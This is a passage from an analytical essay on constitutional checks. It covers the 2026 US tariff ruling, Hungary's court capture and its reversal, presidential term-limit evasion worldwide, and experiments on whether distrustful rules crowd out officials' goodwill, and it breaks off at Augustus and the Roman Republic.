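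After the Court's ruling, the government stopped collecting these tariffs. Trump still wanted them, and his party and voters had not changed, so the ruling itself must have been the reason. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Posner and Vermeule's view, especially since the statute was one of the emergency laws of the 1970s. Defenders of that view could reply that he obeyed because he would have lost support by defying the Court, but that is close to what Pildes had argued.

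Trump complied with the ruling but kept the policy. He immediately proclaimed a new worldwide tariff under a 1974 trade law, which allows up to 15 percent for 150 days unless Congress extends it. The ruling did not settle how importers would recover the estimated $175 billion they had paid, according to Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). By April importers could claim refunds, but Ayar (2026) warned in *Supreme Court Tariff Ruling* that the government would pay only those who filed. The Court had forced the president to use a law with a rate cap and a time limit, about a year after the first tariffs took effect.

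Congress itself could have ended the emergencies behind the tariffs. In October 2025 a few Republican senators joined Democrats to pass resolutions against the tariffs on Brazil, on Canada and on most of the world, but House leaders had blocked such votes in their chamber until the end of January. The House voted against the Canadian tariffs in February 2026, nine days before the Court's ruling. None of these votes came near the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The 1976 emergencies law originally let a simple majority of both chambers end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of procedure in another case in 1983, and since then a president's allies have needed only a third of one chamber to keep an emergency going.

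Congress defended its control of spending even less. In July 2025 it agreed to cancel about $9 billion it had already approved for foreign aid and public broadcasting. In late August Trump asked it to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid and withheld the money while he waited. The law gave Congress 45 days to answer, but the money would expire at the end of September, so the cut could happen even if Congress did nothing. Aid groups sued, and the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion, largely because it thought private groups probably had no right to enforce that law.

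### Hungary captures its checks, twice

Greene (2018), in *Trump as a Constitutional Failure*, argues that the United States relies too much on unwritten habits. Its constitution has only about 7,500 words, and expectations such as keeping presidents out of individual prosecutions depend on a shared sense of what officials may do. When parties treat each other as enemies, each is tempted to abuse the gaps in the written rules and to retaliate when the other does. After a military dictatorship, Brazil wrote a constitution so detailed that it defined usury as interest above 12 percent a year. Greene recommends requiring large majorities for more decisions, so that rivals have to negotiate. Hungary had such a requirement, but it failed when one party was big enough to meet it alone.

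Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can change the constitution and choose the judges of the Constitutional Court. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz changed the rules so that it could nominate judges without opposition support, then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15.

Enlarging a court can speed up its capture. The judges served nine-year terms, so if those terms had been evenly spaced, a seat on the 11-member court would have opened about every ten months. A party starting with no judges would have needed six vacancies, or about five years, to gain a majority. On a court of 15, it would need eight judges, but it could appoint four at once and fill the other four seats through vacancies in a little over three years, less than a four-year parliamentary term. The extra seats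 therefore removed the protection of staggered terms, which would have made a party win a second election before it controlled the court.

Fidesz also removed sitting officials. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticized its changes to the courts, and a judicial reform ended his six-year term early, at the end of 2011. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that Hungary had violated his rights, but he did not get his post back. Fidesz made most of these changes by winning votes under rules it had the power to rewrite.

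On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán with 54 percent of the vote and about 70 percent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that this was almost the mirror image of Fidesz's victory four years earlier. But Orbán's allies still held other offices. A Fiscal Council could veto the budget, and President Tamás Sulyok could dissolve parliament if it failed to pass one by the end of March. The Constitutional Court could strike down new laws. These bodies had done little to restrain Orbán, but they became possible checks on Magyar without any change in their members or legal powers. Levinson and Pildes's theory predicts this shift. The shift also fits the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum's argument, summarized on Election Law Blog, that party and electoral systems can fuse powers that a constitution separates, or separate powers that it fuses.

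Magyar's government asked the Orbán-era officeholders to resign by a deadline and promised not to remove them unlawfully, the way Fidesz had removed Baka. None had resigned when the deadline passed, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026). On July 13 parliament amended the constitution by 139 votes to six, after Fidesz walked out. The amendment ended Sulyok's term and the Fiscal Council's veto, limited members of parliament to 12 years in office, and restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz* (Racz, 2026) counts four judges who would have to leave, including the court's president, while Fidesz says five.

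Sulyok had asked the Constitutional Court to step in, but seven judges withdrew over conflicts of interest. Hartwich (2026) comments in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up* that Orbán had packed the court so thoroughly that too few judges were left to rule on his system. Sulyok then signed the amendment that removed him from office. In August parliament elected Baka as president with 140 votes, and Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) reports that Baka promised to safeguard checks and balances.

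People still dispute whether Tisza repaired the system or captured it in turn. Sulyok argued in the Sándor Palace's *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026) that parliament had elected him lawfully, under rules essentially unchanged since 1990 that no European body had criticized. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* suggests weighing how much an official left by the old regime could obstruct. That test supports removing constitutional judges, who can annul laws, more strongly than removing a president with a weak veto. Whatever the justification, Tisza has shown the next party with two-thirds of the seats that it can do the same.

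Sulyok had also asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law. *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026) reports that the commission first planned an urgent review, then postponed it to October and later to its meeting on December 11–12, 2026. The commission's opinions are not binding, and Baka has been in office since August 19.

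## How often do term limits remove leaders who want to stay?

A term limit, such as the 12 years that Hungary now allows its members of parliament, can remove someone from office when no other safeguard would. To impeach a president, legislators have to allege misconduct and find the votes to convict. To vote a president out, the public needs a rival who can win, and incumbents are hard to beat. *Constitutional End Games* (Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, 2020) puts the 2016 re-election rate at about 97 percent for members of the US House of Representatives and 93 percent for senators. A term limit requires neither an allegation of misconduct nor a winning opponent, and anyone can tell when a leader has to leave by counting the terms.

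Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, think the clarity of term limits very likely makes them easier to enforce. But someone still has to enforce the limits, and presidents have no boss who can reassign them the way a bank's managers rotate its loan officers.

Alexander Hamilton opposed presidential term limits in *The Federalist 72* (1788). He thought the hope of re-election gave a president a reason to behave well, which a ban would remove. A greedy president would take what he could before leaving. An ambitious one, at the height of his power and with no lawful way to keep it, would be much more tempted to risk everything to stay. Hamilton also expected term limits to leave several former presidents wandering about "like discontented ghosts" and to deprive the country of experienced leaders, perhaps in the middle of a war.

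There is some evidence that a last term changes how leaders behave. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case found that American governors who could not run again set taxes and spending differently from those who could, at least when the governor was a Democrat. Hamilton's larger fear is harder to test because leaders without term limits have none to break, so they are a poor comparison group.

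### Sixty attempts to stay

The fullest count comes from Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*. They looked at every country whose constitution limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, except a few very small or unusual ones. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term ended by August 2018. For each country, they wrote a memo on whether the president tried to stay, how, and what happened.

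A formal step, such as an amendment bill or a court case, counted as an attempt. For vaguer proposals, the researchers considered whether the president had done anything concrete and whether the idea had caused unrest. Donald Trump's joke in 2018 about giving a presidency for life "a shot" did not count.

Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts by presidents to stay past their term limits, of which 40 succeeded. None of the presidents openly ignored the constitution, although Ginsburg and colleagues had listed nine leaders in earlier periods who did. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because everybody can see when a term has ended. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution and has never amended it, but in 2018 it amended the limit that would have ended Xi Jinping's presidency in 2023.

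A count of zero is arguably too low, though. In 2009 Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, began to rule by decree without the parliamentary approval that the constitution required for emergency powers.

The article says that about a third of the presidents who reached their limit tried to stay. Its own totals show 60 attempts in 234 expired terms, or 26 percent, and Dixon and Landau, who cited the study before it was published, put the figure at roughly a quarter. Sixty attempts would be a third of only about 180 expired terms, and the article doesn't explain which terms it would exclude. A quarter is the safer figure. The 40 successful attempts make up 17 percent of the 234 expired terms.

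### Five ways around a limit

Versteeg and colleagues sort the attempts by the main route each leader took:

| Route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the leader can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Amending the constitution is probably the most popular way for leaders to get around term limits, because it puts them on the safest legal ground. Rwanda's constitution required a three-quarters vote in both chambers of parliament and a referendum to change its presidential term limit. In 2015, some 3.6 million Rwandans, out of about six million voters, signed petitions for President Paul Kagame to stay. Parliament agreed overwhelmingly, and the official result of the referendum was more than 98 percent in favor.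 The amendment limited future presidents to two five-year terms, but it allowed Kagame to serve another seven-year term first and then two five-year terms, so he could remain in office until 2034.

**A new constitution** can restart a leader's term count because its limits usually apply only to future terms. Evo Morales became president of Bolivia in 2006, and the country adopted a new constitution in 2009 that allowed two consecutive terms. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution. Few leaders seek a new constitution just to stay in office, because an assembly that can rewrite everything is hard to control. In Zimbabwe, for example, Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution, and it introduced the country's first term limits.

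An attempt to get around a term limit counts as successful here if the leader was allowed to run, even if they then lost. Senegal's court accepted the same argument from President Abdoulaye Wade, who lost the 2012 election, partly because voters resented the maneuver.

Morales next turned to **reinterpretation by a court**. In 2016 Bolivian voters narrowly rejected a proposal to let him run again, but the following year the constitutional court struck down the limit. Voters had elected the court's judges, but only from candidates approved by a legislature that Morales's party dominated. The judges ruled that term limits violated the human right to take part in politics. They also held that the drafters of the constitution had never really wanted limits, although four articles of the text contained them.

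Courts in Nicaragua and Honduras had used similar human-rights arguments. Versteeg and colleagues suggested that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the treaty those courts relied on, could settle the matter. In 2021 it did so, advising that nobody has a human right to indefinite re-election. Morales had already resigned in November 2019, after a disputed election, mass protests and a call from the head of the army to step down.

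**A controllable successor** lets a leader obey a term limit while keeping power. Russia's constitution barred a third consecutive term, so in 2008 Vladimir Putin backed Dmitry Medvedev for president, served as prime minister and returned to the presidency four years later. The plan usually fails, because the successor may stop taking orders or never get elected. In 2002 Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, picked the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta, who he thought could "be guided". Senior members of Moi's party who had wanted the job themselves joined the opposition, and Kenyatta lost.

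**Delaying the election** requires a crisis serious enough to serve as an excuse, and it seldom extends a leader's time in office by more than a couple of years. Angola was the exception. President José Eduardo dos Santos's term was due to end in 2002, the year the country's civil war ended. The government kept saying that it needed more time to prepare, and did not hold the next presidential election until 2012. Dos Santos won it under a new constitution that had restarted the count of his terms, and he left in 2017.

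### Who stopped the attempts that failed

Of the 15 amendments that failed, 12 did so because of resistance the president had not expected. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had been in power for 27 years and seemed to have the votes in parliament for another extension. In October 2014, tens of thousands protested, a crowd burned the parliament building, and the army made him resign. In Paraguay, protesters set fire to the congress in 2017 after the senate approved a second term for President Horacio Cartes. He withdrew in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción.

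Resistance in Malawi took longer to form and did less damage. In 2002 President Bakili Muluzi bribed some legislators and intimidated others, and came within three votes of abolishing the limit. He then tried a milder proposal for one extra term, but by then churches, students, business people and foreign donors had organized against him, and the bill failed in committee.

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents should build broad movements and not rely on courts. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Resistance explains most of the failed attempts to overstay, but we can't infer from that how often resistance works. In Cameroon, security forces killed dozens of people during riots in 2008, and President Paul Biya still got his amendment. In Burundi, President Pierre Nkurunziza survived deadly protests and an attempted coup in 2015 and served a third term. Estimating how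 often resistance works would require counting all the large protests against overstaying presidents, including those that failed.

Ambitious colleagues can also stop a president from staying. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against the amendment to lift the term limit. Term limits give senior politicians a reason to wait for their turn, and a president who abolishes the limit removes that reason. Madison wanted rivals in different branches of government to check each other, and in these cases rivals within one party did so.

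Courts have a poor record by comparison. They helped the president in 30 percent of the successful attempts, and according to the study, only Colombia's constitutional court has stopped a sitting president from running again. In 2010 it blocked a referendum on allowing President Álvaro Uribe a third term. The judges ruled 7–2 that the process had been defective, and 5–4 that a change this large would replace the constitution, which only a constitutional assembly could do. Uribe left office, although some polls had put his approval at around 90 percent.

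In 2009, Niger's constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum that would let him stay in office past his term limit. He dismissed the judges, appointed new ones and held the referendum. The army overthrew him in February 2010.

Two other cases in the study suggest that courts matter a little more than its headline finding implies. In 2011 the wife of Guatemala's president, Álvaro Colom, divorced him so that she could run to succeed him despite a ban on close relatives. The country's highest court treated the divorce as a way around the ban and kept her off the ballot. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice upheld Guyana's term limit after a local court had sided with a former president's supporters. Guyana's politicians couldn't easily pack or dismiss the Caribbean court, because it serves several countries.

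### How many wanted to stay?

Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, but that isn't the rate at which limits fail, because presidents who expect to lose usually don't try. This selection strongly affects the study's figures. All 16 of the amendment attempts it classes as bids to abolish the limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 it classes as bids for extra terms failed. (Muluzi tried both and failed at both, so the study presumably classed him by his second, milder proposal.) It can't be easier to get people to agree to unlimited terms than to one more, so the presidents who sought abolition were probably mostly very powerful ones.

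The main difficulty is that we don't know how many of the presidents who left without trying to stay wanted another term. This happened on 174 of the 234 occasions. If none of those presidents wanted to stay, then only 60 presidents did, and 20 of them (33 percent) failed to remain in office. If all of them wanted to stay, 194 of 234 failed, or 83 percent. If half did, the figure is about 73 percent.

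Even these figures may overstate the effect of term limits, since they include every departure. Some presidents might have lost the next election, and others may have left because their country expected them to. American presidents followed a two-term custom from George Washington until Franklin Roosevelt, though no law required it. Versteeg and colleagues wrote that no study had yet estimated how much difference the limits themselves make.

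### The record since 2018

In *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026), Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, counts at least 36 countries where the current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. One is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni said when he took power in 1986 that Africa's problem was "leaders who want to overstay in power." Uganda abolished its presidential term limit in 2005 and its presidential age limit in 2017, and Museveni is still in office at 81.

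The 36 countries can't be compared directly with the 60 attempts, because Freedom House counted leaders in power now, some of whom changed the rules twenty years ago, and left out everyone who tried and failed. Leaders who evade a limit also stay in such a count longer than those who obey it. But evasion clearly continues. In 2025 alone, presidents in six countries cleared the way to stay longer: Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau.

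More than 85 percent of the presidents trying to prolong their rule govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries rated Partly Free. Freedom House takes this as a sign that democratic institutions protect against evasion of term limits. This is plausible because a president who already controls the courts and the press can remove a limit more easily. Causation could also run the other way, since a president who stays for decades has time to fill the courts with friends and ruin the opposition. In the earlier study, 46 of the 60 attempts came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections.

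Freedom House scores countries partly on how they choose their leaders, so evading term limits can lower a country's rating. A fairer comparison would use each country's rating from several years before the president's last term ended.

El Salvador's constitution banned consecutive presidential terms and barred any amendment to the rule that presidents must alternate. In May 2021, a legislature controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the constitutional judges, and four months later the new judges ruled that he could run again. He began a second consecutive term in 2024, although the constitution still prohibited it, as 14ymedio's *El Tribunal Supremo oficializa la candidatura de Bukele* (2026) points out.

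The legislature then changed the constitution's text. Amendments had needed the approval of two successive legislatures, so voters could object in the election between them. The legislature finished abolishing that rule in January 2025. On July 31 it voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election and lengthen the presidential term from five years to six. It also shortened Bukele's current term, moving the next election to 2027.

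Bukele submitted his candidacy on November 19, 2026 (Europa Press, *Bukele se presenta a las elecciones de 2027*, 2026). The electoral tribunal made it official a few days later, citing the 2025 reform (Puranoticia, *Tribunal de El Salvador oficializa candidatura de Nayib Bukele*). A win could keep him in power until 2033 (Ruiz, *Bukele Files to Run Again, Aiming for a Third Term to 2033*, 2026).

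Nayib Bukele of El Salvador won about 85 percent of the vote in 2024, so an enforced term limit would have removed a leader whom most voters wanted. His supporters see that as a good argument against term limits. But a limit that exempted popular presidents would restrain only those whom voters were ready to remove anyway.

### Trump and the Twenty-Second Amendment

The American limit is much harder to change. The Twenty-Second Amendment provides that nobody "shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice", and Trump won in 2016 and 2024. Repealing it would normally take two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so any 13 states could block repeal.

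Trump has nonetheless kept talking about a third term. He wore a "Trump 2028" hat at a press dinner in July 2026, though in August he called the law against a third term "very strong" (Roll Call, *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked*, 2026). At a rally in Iowa on October 22 he said, "I think I have the right to run again" (EconoTimes, *Trump Says He Has a Right to Run Again Despite Two-Election Limit*), but acknowledged that the law doesn't allow it (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump says he has the right to run for a third term*, 2026). Just before the November midterm elections he said on a podcast that he would love to run but that the amendment prevents it (Free Press Journal, *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*).

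None of this would count as an attempt under the rules Versteeg and colleagues used, because he has taken no concrete step. Hints can still help a president near the end of a last term, when allies start to look for the next leader. Roll Call cites a professor who says Roosevelt's "hedging" about a third term in 1940 kept other Democrats "frozen".

### Letting leaders come back

Dixon and Landau think the American limit is a poor model for other countries. A president who obeys a lifetime ban is certain to lose power and gains only an uncertain boost to his reputation. They call this the end-game problem, and Hamilton had a similar worry. Making the ban harder to amend can worsen the problem by pushing the president towards other ways of keeping power, such as capturing the courts.

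They recommend banning only consecutive terms, so that a president must leave but may run again later. A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a president values another term at 100 points, thinks an attempt to stay has a two-thirds chance of success, and would lose 100 points by failing, through disgrace or exile. The attempt is then worth

2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 100 ≈ 33 points.

A president under a lifetime ban gains nothing by leaving, so the president tries to stay. If the president could run again later with a 40 percent chance of winning, leaving would be worth 40 points, and it would make more sense to go.

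While a president is out of office, rivals in the party can build a following, and voters may discover that the country can manage without the former president. Chile bans consecutive presidential terms. Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera alternated as president from 2006 to 2022, and neither tried to remove the rule.

By the same calculation, a softer limit works less well on the dominant presidents who worry people most than on those who are unsure of their strength. A president who is 90 percent sure of success values the attempt at 80 points, and would prefer to leave only if the chance of coming back were above 80 percent.

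Putin is also an awkward example for the proposal. He obeyed a ban on consecutive terms in 2008 and ran the country as prime minister. When he neared the limit again, he had the constitution changed in 2020 so that his earlier terms no longer counted. Defense One's *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy* (2020) described the changes, while they were still under way, as very likely meant to keep him in power after 2024. Dixon and Landau recognize the danger of what they call shadow presidents. They would bar relatives and close associates from standing in for a former leader, and would give former presidents respectable non-partisan work.

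Another proposal would let a country loosen its limit only for future presidents, so the sitting president would have little to gain from the change. Rwanda did nearly the reverse by loosening the limit for Kagame and keeping it for everyone after him.

The way a legislature votes on amendments may matter too. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) looks at countries that became democratic from the 1970s onwards and compares those where the two chambers vote together on an amendment with those where each votes separately. Suppose a lower house has 300 members and a senate 100, and an amendment needs two-thirds. A president with 220 supporters in the lower house and 50 in the senate has 270 out of 400, just enough to win a joint vote. If the chambers vote separately, the president falls 17 votes short in the senate.

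Requiring two chambers to vote separately helps protect a term limit only if the chambers differ. A senate elected on a different date, or one that represents regions instead of population, is more likely to include enough opponents to block a change. Rwanda's chambers voted separately in 2015, and both easily passed the change that let Kagame stay. El Salvador has only one chamber, so once its legislature no longer had to wait for an election, Bukele's party could change the limit in a single day.

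## Do rules that assume the worst make officeholders behave worse?

Term limits remove good presidents along with bad ones, and two-person rules treat every missile officer as a possible saboteur. People who know that a rule assumes the worst of them may stop trying to behave better than it assumes. The economist Bruno Frey argued this in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (1997). He accepted that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but he also wanted it to convey trust in citizens and politicians. He feared that a constitution built on Hume's maxim would weaken the civic virtue that leads most people to behave well voluntarily.

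### Discouraging the honest, attracting the dishonest

Distrust could make people already in a post behave worse. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, give two psychological reasons. People who feel controlled stop seeing good conduct as their own choice and leave responsibility for it to the rule. People whose goodwill goes unrecognized lose some self-respect, and with it their motivation. Frey and his colleagues compare this to paying a friend for cooking you dinner. They add that the damage can spread to matters the rule does not cover. For example, an official who resents accounting for every taxi ride might also stop warning the minister about bad plans.

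They looked for evidence in Swiss tax returns from 1965, 1970 and 1978. In cantons where citizens decided many questions directly, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, or about 1,600 francs per taxpayer. In cantons that left decisions to elected representatives, it was four points above the average. Neither the frequency of audits nor the size of the penalty had a statistically clear effect.

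This is weak evidence about officeholders. The study measured taxpayers, and the cantons may have differed in ways it did not capture. Referendums also let voters overrule politicians, so the cantons with more honest taxpayers placed tighter limits on their legislators. Frey and colleagues also observe that evasion is higher in countries whose tax laws presume cheating, such as Italy, but a government may write such laws because its taxpayers already cheat.

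Rules that assume the worst could also change who applies for a post. Public-spirited candidates may want respect and room to use their judgment, while dishonest ones want whatever the post allows them to take. A strict audit should improve the pool of applicants if it only slightly offends honest candidates and removes most of what dishonest ones could expect to steal. A rule that humiliates officeholders without reducing what they can steal should make the pool worse.

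Dice experiments give some support to this reasoning. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that Indian students who appeared to cheat more were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in Denmark, where officials have far fewer chances to take bribes. The two countries also differ in how public and private pay compare, so opportunities for corruption may not fully explain the difference. Politics may also attract the wrong people under any rules. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* cites Friedrich Hayek's suggestion that political competition favors the unscrupulous few.

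### A minimum that lowered the average

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, is the best-known experiment on how control affects people already in a job. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

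Most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum gift than when the principal left them free. With a minimum of 10 points, the average gift was 17.5 points, compared with 23 when agents were free to choose. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a minimum would always have raised their gifts. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

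A low minimum is the most likely to backfire. Suppose that with no minimum, seven agents in ten would give 30 points and the other three nothing, for an average of 21. A minimum of 5 offends the seven, who cut their gifts to 20, while the other three give the required 5. The average falls to 15.5. A minimum of 25 may offend people just as much, but nobody can give less than 25, so the principal gets more than the original average of 21.

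Later experiments have mostly confirmed that some people give less under control, but not that the principal usually ends up worse off. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed the hidden costs, though whether control left the principal better off varied between groups of students. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, classes their result as mixed. A 2007 replication by Hagemann found a gap of 5.3 points, close to the original 5.5, but it had only 30 agents per condition, too few to rule out chance.

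### Who imposes the rule, and on whom

Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, suspected that people mind how a rule is made more than the rule itself. They had 464 students in Pennsylvania play a similar game for 20 rounds, with a new partner drawn at random each time. The agent's 120 points were worth $6, and the minimum was 4 points, or 20 cents. Before each round, partners could make a non-binding promise to each other that whoever became the agent would give 40 points.

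In one version, a player could impose the minimum on the other player alone. In another, a player chosen at random could impose it before either knew who would be the agent, so it might bind either of them. In the third, it took effect only if both players asked for it before learning their roles. Among pairs who had made the promise, the average gifts were:

| How the minimum came about | Partner did not want it | Partner wanted it |
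|---|---|---|
| One player imposed it on the other | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| One player imposed it on whoever became the agent | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Both players had to agree to it | 19.8 | 22.2 |

Control clearly reduced giving only when one player imposed it on the other. The smaller drop in the second version could easily be due to chance, and in the third version gifts were slightly higher when the partner wanted the minimum. Among pairs who had made no promise, asking for the minimum raised gifts a little in all three versions, presumably because those pairs had less goodwill to lose.

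A fair procedure helped generosity less than these differences suggest. When the partner wanted the minimum, people gave about the same amount in every version, and slightly less under mutual consent than under one-sided control. The largest change came when the partner didn't want the minimum, where gifts fell from 29.3 to 19.8. Kessler and Leider therefore show that consent removes the penalty for asking for a rule, but not that people who have agreed to a rule are more generous than people who have had one forced on them.

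All these experiments measure how much people give beyond what a rule requires. They don't measure betrayal, and no agent in them could seriously harm the principal, so they are better evidence that distrust makes officials less helpful than that it leads them to betray their office.

If officeholders become less helpful, security can still suffer, because overseers are officeholders too. A rule can require two people to be in the room, but it can't easily make them pay attention or report something odd that no regulation mentions. If distrust discourages that kind of effort, a safeguard can reduce the vigilance it depends on.

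### Does politics produce knaves anyway?

Defenders of constitutions that assume officeholders are knaves reply that politics makes people behave badly under any constitution. A candidate needs money from donors, a nomination from a party and votes from people who may be wrong about which policies would help them. A candidate who refuses to flatter any of these groups is likely to lose to one who is willing to.

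Party membership also dilutes shame, as Hume observed. In Farrant and Paganelli's reading, all the members share the loss of reputation when one of them cheats. If a party has 200 members and the disgrace falls on them equally, the cheat bears half a percent of it. Relaxing the constitution would leave these pressures in place, so strict rules may have much less virtue to destroy than Frey supposed.

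The same defenders argue that officeholders are more likely to become virtuous with constraints than without them. Frey's preferred check is to let citizens overturn laws by referendum and propose their own. If that replaced separated powers and a second chamber, legislators would have wide discretion between popular votes and would be tempted to abuse it. A minister who has to award contracts by open bidding may come to see that as the normal way to do it. Strict rules also protect honest politicians from having to match their rivals' cheating to survive.

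These arguments are plausible, but nobody has tested them by giving similar legislatures strict and lenient constitutions and comparing how their members behave. Goodin (1997), in *On Constitutional Design*, is more hopeful about how office affects people, arguing that jurors genuinely try to suppress their personal feelings and that officials under oath try to resist private profit. If so, politics does not make everyone a knave. But courts also exclude jurors with a stake in the case and restrict what the rest may hear, so strict rules evidently don't prevent jurors from taking the job seriously.

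### When lost goodwill is a price worth paying

Whether to accept some crowding out depends on how much damage one bad officeholder can do. Suppose 10 of a ministry's 1,000 officials each pad their expenses by $2,000 a year. Strict checks stop all of the padding, but the other 990 officials resent the checks, and each withholds one hour of unpaid work worth $40. The public saves $20,000 but loses $39,600 worth of work.

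The same loss of goodwill would be trivial next to an unauthorized missile launch. For dangers of that size, the worry is that distrust might create more people willing to attempt the act. Let *p* be the share of officeholders who would attempt it without the safeguard, *p′* the share who would attempt it with the safeguard in place, and *e* the fraction of attempts that the safeguard stops. It still reduces the danger if

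*p′* × (1 − *e*) < *p*.

A lock that stops nine attempts in ten is worth having unless resentment makes attempts ten times as common. Nothing in the experiments suggests an effect nearly that large. But if a deterrent stops only one attempt in five, a 25 percent rise in attempts would cancel its benefit. Crowding out is therefore a better argument against weak rules than against strong ones, provided that resentment doesn't also make the second keyholder easier to recruit.

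The risk that distrustful rules make officeholders behave worse can still be a reason to use strong rules sparingly. Compartmentalizing information on the Manhattan Project wasted some of its scientists' time and lost some of their goodwill. An institution that applies equally strict rules to low-stakes matters, such as parking permits, will lose time and goodwill too, but prevent little harm.

### Trust first, with sanctions in reserve

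Philip Pettit proposes a middle course in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996). He calls the usual approach "deviant-centred" because designers set penalties for the worst person they can imagine and apply them to everybody. His own "complier-centred" approach starts from people who already behave well without calculating what they will gain, and is meant to keep them from starting to calculate.

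Designers would try screens first. If those were not enough, they would add rewards and penalties that honest people would not resent, especially the good or bad opinion of others. They would reserve heavier sanctions for people who broke the rules anyway, and increase them if the misconduct continued.

An experiment at day-care centers in Haifa shows the kind of damage Pettit wants to avoid. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) reported that late pickups roughly doubled when centers began fining parents for them. Parents seem to have treated the small fine as the price of extra care. Lateness stayed high after the centers dropped the fine, so an institution that damages goodwill may not get it back by repealing the rule.

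Pettit gives no clear example of how escalating sanctions would work for politicians, and raising them slowly is risky. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck 2000) studied contracts in which one party has to commit first and hope that the other performs. Its model predicted that people would keep their word when enforcement was weak or strong, but not in between, and a laboratory experiment supported this. With weak enforcement, people deal only with partners they trust, so a trustworthy person gains from being known as one. With moderate enforcement, people feel safe enough to deal with anyone, but cheats can still profit. Penalties that increase gradually could stay in that middle range for a long time.

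Pettit's sequence also works only if the institution can survive the first offense. A ministry can forgive a false expense claim and watch the official more closely afterwards. If a missile crew's first offense is a launch, the heavier sanctions come too late. For such powers, a safeguard that blocks misuse has to be in place from the start, and designers can only try to make it less insulting.

The easiest way to keep a safeguard from seeming like an accusation is to apply it to everyone. A bank that sends all its vault staff on two weeks' leave accuses none of them, but sending only one clerk home looks like an investigation. The two-person rule has the same advantage, because the missile officers watch each other. Making the control less personal may also help. Frey and colleagues argue that control damages motivation more when the person imposing it deals closely with the person under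 it. If they are right, people should resent a lock less than a supervisor who stands behind them, though none of these experiments compared the two.

Agreeing on a rule before anyone knows whom it will bind also helps, as in Kessler and Leider's experiment. Goodin points out that people drafting a lasting constitution are in a similar position, since they can't tell where their interests will lie decades later. He concedes that people rarely reason this way in practice. Only one recorded speech at the US Constitutional Convention came close, and the speaker was thinking of the delegates' children.

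Asking officeholders to consent to the rules that restrain them is dangerous, because a president who may approve each limit may also refuse it. It is safer to ask for consent before they take office. Candidates who find the limits insulting can decline the office, but once they accept it, they should have no power to withdraw their agreement.

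## How did Augustus gain sole control while Republican offices survived?

Augustus never publicly rejected the limits the Roman Republic placed on its officeholders. He defeated his last armed rival in 30 BC and ruled alone until his death in AD 14. Throughout those years, Romans still chose consuls and tribunes every year, and he refused the dictatorship when they offered it. He left most of the Republic's offices in place and gathered their powers for himself.

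### How the Republic limited its officeholders

The Republic had no written constitution. Fagan, in *Augustus (31 B.C. - 14 A.D.)*, describes it as a set of agreed procedures that tradition had hardened. Officials, most of whom served for a year, ran the government. They answered to the senate, a council made up mostly of former officials, and to assemblies of citizens, which elected them and passed laws. Several rules limited what any one person could do:

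- Two consuls headed the government and commanded armies for one year, and each could block the other's acts.
- Ten tribunes, elected every year by the common people (the plebeians), could each veto a bill, a senate decree or an official's act. Religious law protected them from violence.
- A former consul had to wait ten years before holding the office again.
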